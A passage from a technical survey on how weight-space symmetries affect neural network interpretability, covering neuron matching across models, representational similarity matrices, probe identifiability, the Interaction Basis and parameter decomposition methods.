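Other experiments show partial agreement between the neurons of different networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, with a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons. For small image classifiers with about 91% accuracy, the joined network lost less than 10% at all but one layer. With a connecting layer that could apply any linear map, it lost almost nothing. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that neuron axes align better than chance between image classifiers with different random starts, architectures and training data. These results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues, because neurons can match better than random directions and still match poorly.

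Language models show a weaker version of this pattern in the residual stream, where no activation function acts on single coordinates. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared Pythia-160M with 12 other language models. They paired each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of the other that correlated best with it on some sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher in the models' own coordinates for all 12 pairs. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than the models' own coordinates.

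The function does not require this preference, since in many transformers one can rotate the whole residual stream and compensate in the neighboring weights. The preference must therefore come from which of the equivalent settings training leads to. In a separate comparison of Pythia models that differed only in random initialization and data order, the average advantage of the models' own coordinates rose from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam's separate step size for each weight may be one cause.

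Training runs can also share a basis because they share layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random initialization. The neurons of the later layers then matched much better, in both ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers. Both architectures have residual connections, which may carry the coordinates of the early layers forward.

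### Identical functions with different similarity matrices

A representational similarity matrix describes a layer's activity without referring to single neurons. It lists the inner product of the activity vectors for every pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare artificial networks with brains, usually by correlating the entries of two matrices. Reordering the neurons or rotating the activity vectors leaves the matrix unchanged, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling a ReLU neuron by λ multiplies that neuron's contribution to every entry by λ².

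Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how much the matrix can change while the function stays the same. Their example is the XOR task, which has four inputs (±1, ±1). The correct label is 1 if the two signs differ and 0 if they agree. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons, of which 296 reached a loss close to zero. The solutions fell into six types, which form two families. Apart from scale, one solution from each family is

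f(x, y) = 2 ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x + 2) + 1

g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y + 2) − 2 ReLU(x + y) − 1

Both functions output 1 when the signs differ and −1 when they agree. They are still different functions because, at the origin, f is −1 and g is 1.

The table lists the inner products for the six pairs of inputs. The last column is for a network that computes f and has a third hidden neuron, ReLU(3x + 3y + 6), whose outgoing weight is zero.

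| Pair of inputs | f | g | f with the spare neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 80 |

The columns for f and g have a correlation of −0.03. The last column, for f with a spare neuron that does not affect the output at any input, has a correlation of only 0.08 with the original column for f but 0.99 with the column for g. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, or different functions with almost perfectly correlated ones. Theiss and colleagues construct pairs of both kinds in this way, and did not find the identical-function pairs by training.

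They prove that all the symmetries they consider for networks with one hidden layer, including duplicate and cancelling groups of neurons, change the activities through just three operations and their inverses:

- **Addition** gives the layer a new feature, as the spare neuron does.
- **Duplication** repeats a feature that is already there, which increases its contribution to the matrix.
- **Scaling** multiplies a feature by a nonzero number.

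For any fixed reference matrix, the range of correlations that equivalent ReLU networks can reach grows with width, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most the input dimension plus one, as in many tests with images, the correlation can typically be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 test images, 4,949 neurons beyond the smallest possible number are always enough to reach the limit.

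A rule for choosing among equivalent networks can remove this freedom. One such rule is to choose a ReLU network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. This network has no spare neurons, because they would add to the sum without helping to compute the function. Each remaining neuron is balanced, so its contribution to the similarity matrix depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing lengths, which rescaling cannot change.

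Only reversed neurons could still make the similarity matrix ambiguous. Theiss and colleagues rule them out with a linear independence condition, much like the one Ramakrishnan uses for identifiability. Each fold has a matrix of the products of its outgoing weights with its incoming weights and bias. If these matrices are linearly independent, and the network needs no extra neurons to supply a linear term, the similarity matrix is unique and stays the same at every larger width. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions.

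Weight decay favors networks of this kind, but training may stop before reaching one, as Laurent and colleagues found for small MNIST networks. The uniqueness result therefore applies to an ideal end point of training and does not guarantee that the similarity matrices of actual networks are comparable.

### When identical outputs determine the last layer

We can infer much more from identical outputs about a language model's last hidden layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, May 2026) proved that if two models give identical output scores, an invertible linear map relates their final hidden vectors. The map may also include a shift if the output layers have biases.

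The proof is short. Let h(x) and h′(x) be the final hidden vectors, both with d coordinates, and let R and R′ be the matrices that turn them into scores. Identical scores mean that R′h′(x) = Rh(x) for every input x. If the columns of R′ are linearly independent, some matrix L satisfies LR′ = I, and therefore

h′(x) = LR h(x)

Swapping the two models in the same argument gives a map in the other direction. The two maps are inverses if the hidden vectors span all d dimensions and the columns of R are also linearly independent.

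The XOR networks do not meet these conditions because they have more hidden neurons than outputs. A language model usually has far more outputs than coordinates in its final layer's representation, since it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Even when the theorem applies, the similarity matrices can differ, because a linear map does not always preserve inner products.

The result matters for probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a text is harmful. If a linear probe works on h, another linear probe gives exactly the same scores on h′. A probe limited to a few neurons may have no such counterpart. Lee and Kondor prove that the only families of probes with finitely many adjustable coefficients that always contain a counterpart, under every invertible linear map and shift, are the polynomials up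 to some fixed degree. A family limited to a few terms may not contain one. For example, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the single product h₁h₂ into (a² − b²)/2 in the new coordinates a and b. In their tests, quadratic probes with all terms gave the same scores after a change of coordinates, while probes limited to a few products did not.

Separately trained models do not have identical outputs, so in practice the theorem holds at best approximately. Lee and Kondor bound the error, which can be large if some directions in the final layer barely affect the scores. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

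### The Interaction Basis

Instead of checking whether a description survives a rewrite, one can design a description that has to. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose such a description, called the Interaction Basis. It replaces a layer's neurons with new coordinates, computed from two matrices:

1. G is the average over the data of the products of each pair of activities. It records which directions are active and how strongly.
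2. M is the average of the products of the outputs' derivatives with respect to each pair of activities. It records which directions affect the output.

The new coordinates make both matrices diagonal and leave out every direction that is never active or has no effect on the output. Suppose now that someone applies an invertible matrix A to the layer's activities and compensates in the next weights. G becomes AGAᵀ, and M becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀMA⁻¹, so

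GM becomes AGAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀMA⁻¹ = A(GM)A⁻¹

The eigenvalues of GM stay the same. If they are all different, so do the new coordinates, apart from their signs.

The small network 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2) shows a drawback of this invariance. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the eigenvalues of GM are 13.67 and 0, however the neurons are scaled. The only remaining coordinate is the output itself. The Interaction Basis merges the two neurons, even though they switch on at different inputs, because it is invariant to all linear changes of coordinates, not just those that ReLU allows.

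Bushnaq and colleagues report that a variant of the method gave sparse, modular and interpretable descriptions of toy models but was much less useful for large language models. This may be because the basis cannot have more directions than the layer has neurons, while a network may use more features than that. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better method might need more directions than neurons.

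### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition looks for structure in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part of the weight matrix has rank one, so its output depends only on the activity along one direction v and is always a multiple of one direction u. The remainder Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the parts. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

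Adversarial parameter decomposition trains the parts together with a second network that gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 for every token. Removing parts with importance 0, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output. Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimizer chooses to change the output as much as possible.

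To see how a function-preserving rewrite affects the parts, let A be a matrix that reorders and rescales the neurons of a ReLU layer. The rewrite replaces the incoming matrix W₁ with AW₁ and the outgoing matrix W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The parts change in the same way:

A(uvᵀ) = (Au)vᵀ and (uvᵀ)A⁻¹ = u((A⁻¹)ᵀv)ᵀ

The new parts still have rank one and, together with the new remainder, still add up to the weights. A part of the incoming matrix keeps the direction it reads, and a part of the outgoing matrix keeps the direction it writes to. If one removes the same share of the same parts from the old and new networks, A still relates what is left, so the outputs remain equal. It follows that only one of the five terms in the training loss depends on scale, provided the second network still assigns the same importances:

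| Loss term | What it penalizes | Changes under rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | Changes in the output after random removals | No |
| Adversarial ablation | Changes in the output after the most damaging removals found | No |
| Importance | The total importance of the parts | No |
| Frequency | Parts that are important for many tokens | No |
| Remainder | The squared entries of Δ | Yes |

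If the parts reproduce an incoming weight of 3 as 2.9, the squared error is 0.01. Rescaling the neuron by 10 turns these numbers into 30 and 29, and the squared error becomes 1, although the error affects the output by the same amount. Permutation doesn't change the squared error because it only reorders the entries of Δ.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its feedforward neurons cannot be rescaled in this way because they use GELU activations, but the matrices in its attention layers can be. Multiplying a value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it multiplies the value matrix's remainder penalty by 100 and divides the output matrix's by 100. Alongside importance, Bushnaq and colleagues use a measure of how strongly a part of the value matrix responds to a token, and the same rescaling multiplies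 this measure by 10.

Most parts of the attention matrices spread over several heads. Function-preserving changes inside an attention layer can reorder heads and mix the coordinates within a head, but they cannot mix two heads, so the number of heads that a part involves stays the same.

The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important for a given token. The model's loss on new text was 2.71, and it rose to 2.84 when unimportant parts were removed at random. Targeted removals did more harm. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. The parts therefore only approximately meet the requirement of being removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

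A decomposition that is invariant under rewriting can still depend on the random seed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares two decompositions of this same model that started from different seeds. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions written and 0.51 for the directions read, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both decompositions used the same weights, so weight-space symmetries cannot explain the difference.

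### Decomposing larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) criticized parameter decomposition because weights alone allow many decompositions and do not show which of them the model uses, and because the existing method learns mainly from the final output, which makes it hard to apply to large models. The paper's alternative ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature of the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output.

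The comparison used one matrix from each of three pretrained models. A language model judged each part by trying to pick the odd one out of five examples, four on which the part was active and one from another part. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For a feedforward matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 20% of the time with the parts from adversarial decomposition and 62% with those from the new method. The older method's parts also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the new method.

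This is good evidence that the older method does not transfer easily to larger models, but weaker evidence about which parts describe the computation better, because the test measures whether examples look alike. Cao and colleagues also leave out the training terms that make parts removable in any combination, after finding that these terms had mixed or negative effects.

Their loss also has a scale problem, because it measures errors at the output of a single matrix. Multiplying a value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 makes the errors measured for the value matrix larger, even though the network computes the same function.

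In July 2026, before this criticism was published, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried to reduce the amount of computation by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaving the rest in a single remainder. For code in CSS, the web-styling language, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

They also applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They swapped the directions that two pairs of parts write to, which made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np" but barely changed its predictions on most other text. The edit shows that these parts have the predicted effect, although the model is far smaller than Gemma-2-2B.

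### The debate over coordinates

Cosma Shalizi stresses that data can identify at most an equivalence class, and he is reluctant to interpret single units at all. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed coordinate-free interpretation, which looks for structure that does not depend on the coordinates used to describe a network's internal activity.

The usual objection to the coordinate-free view is that activation functions single out a basis. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a ReLU layer is no longer a ReLU layer after a rotation. Defenders of the view can answer that the activation function can be rotated too. If σ is the original function and A is the rotation, the rotated layer can use AσA⁻¹, which computes the same thing in a more complicated form. The disagreement is then about whether the simpler form reflects anything the network has learned. Network dissection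 suggests that it does for ReLU layers, because neurons match human concepts more often than rotated directions do.

The reply is weaker for attention layers and the residual stream, where no activation function fixes the coordinates. The slight preference in language models shows that their coordinates are not completely arbitrary. But the best rotation aligns two models much better than their own coordinates do, so looking only at single coordinates will miss most of what the models share.

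Coordinate-free methods such as similarity matrices can also miss rotations, which alter what a ReLU layer computes, while registering rescalings that leave the computation unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues correct for this by dividing each neuron's activities by their overall length and then matching neurons one to one. On four layers of separately trained image classifiers, their measure gave similarities between 0.44 and 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.51 to 0.77 for a similar measure that allows rotations. Spare neurons can still distort the corrected measure, because they add activity that is not needed to compute the function.
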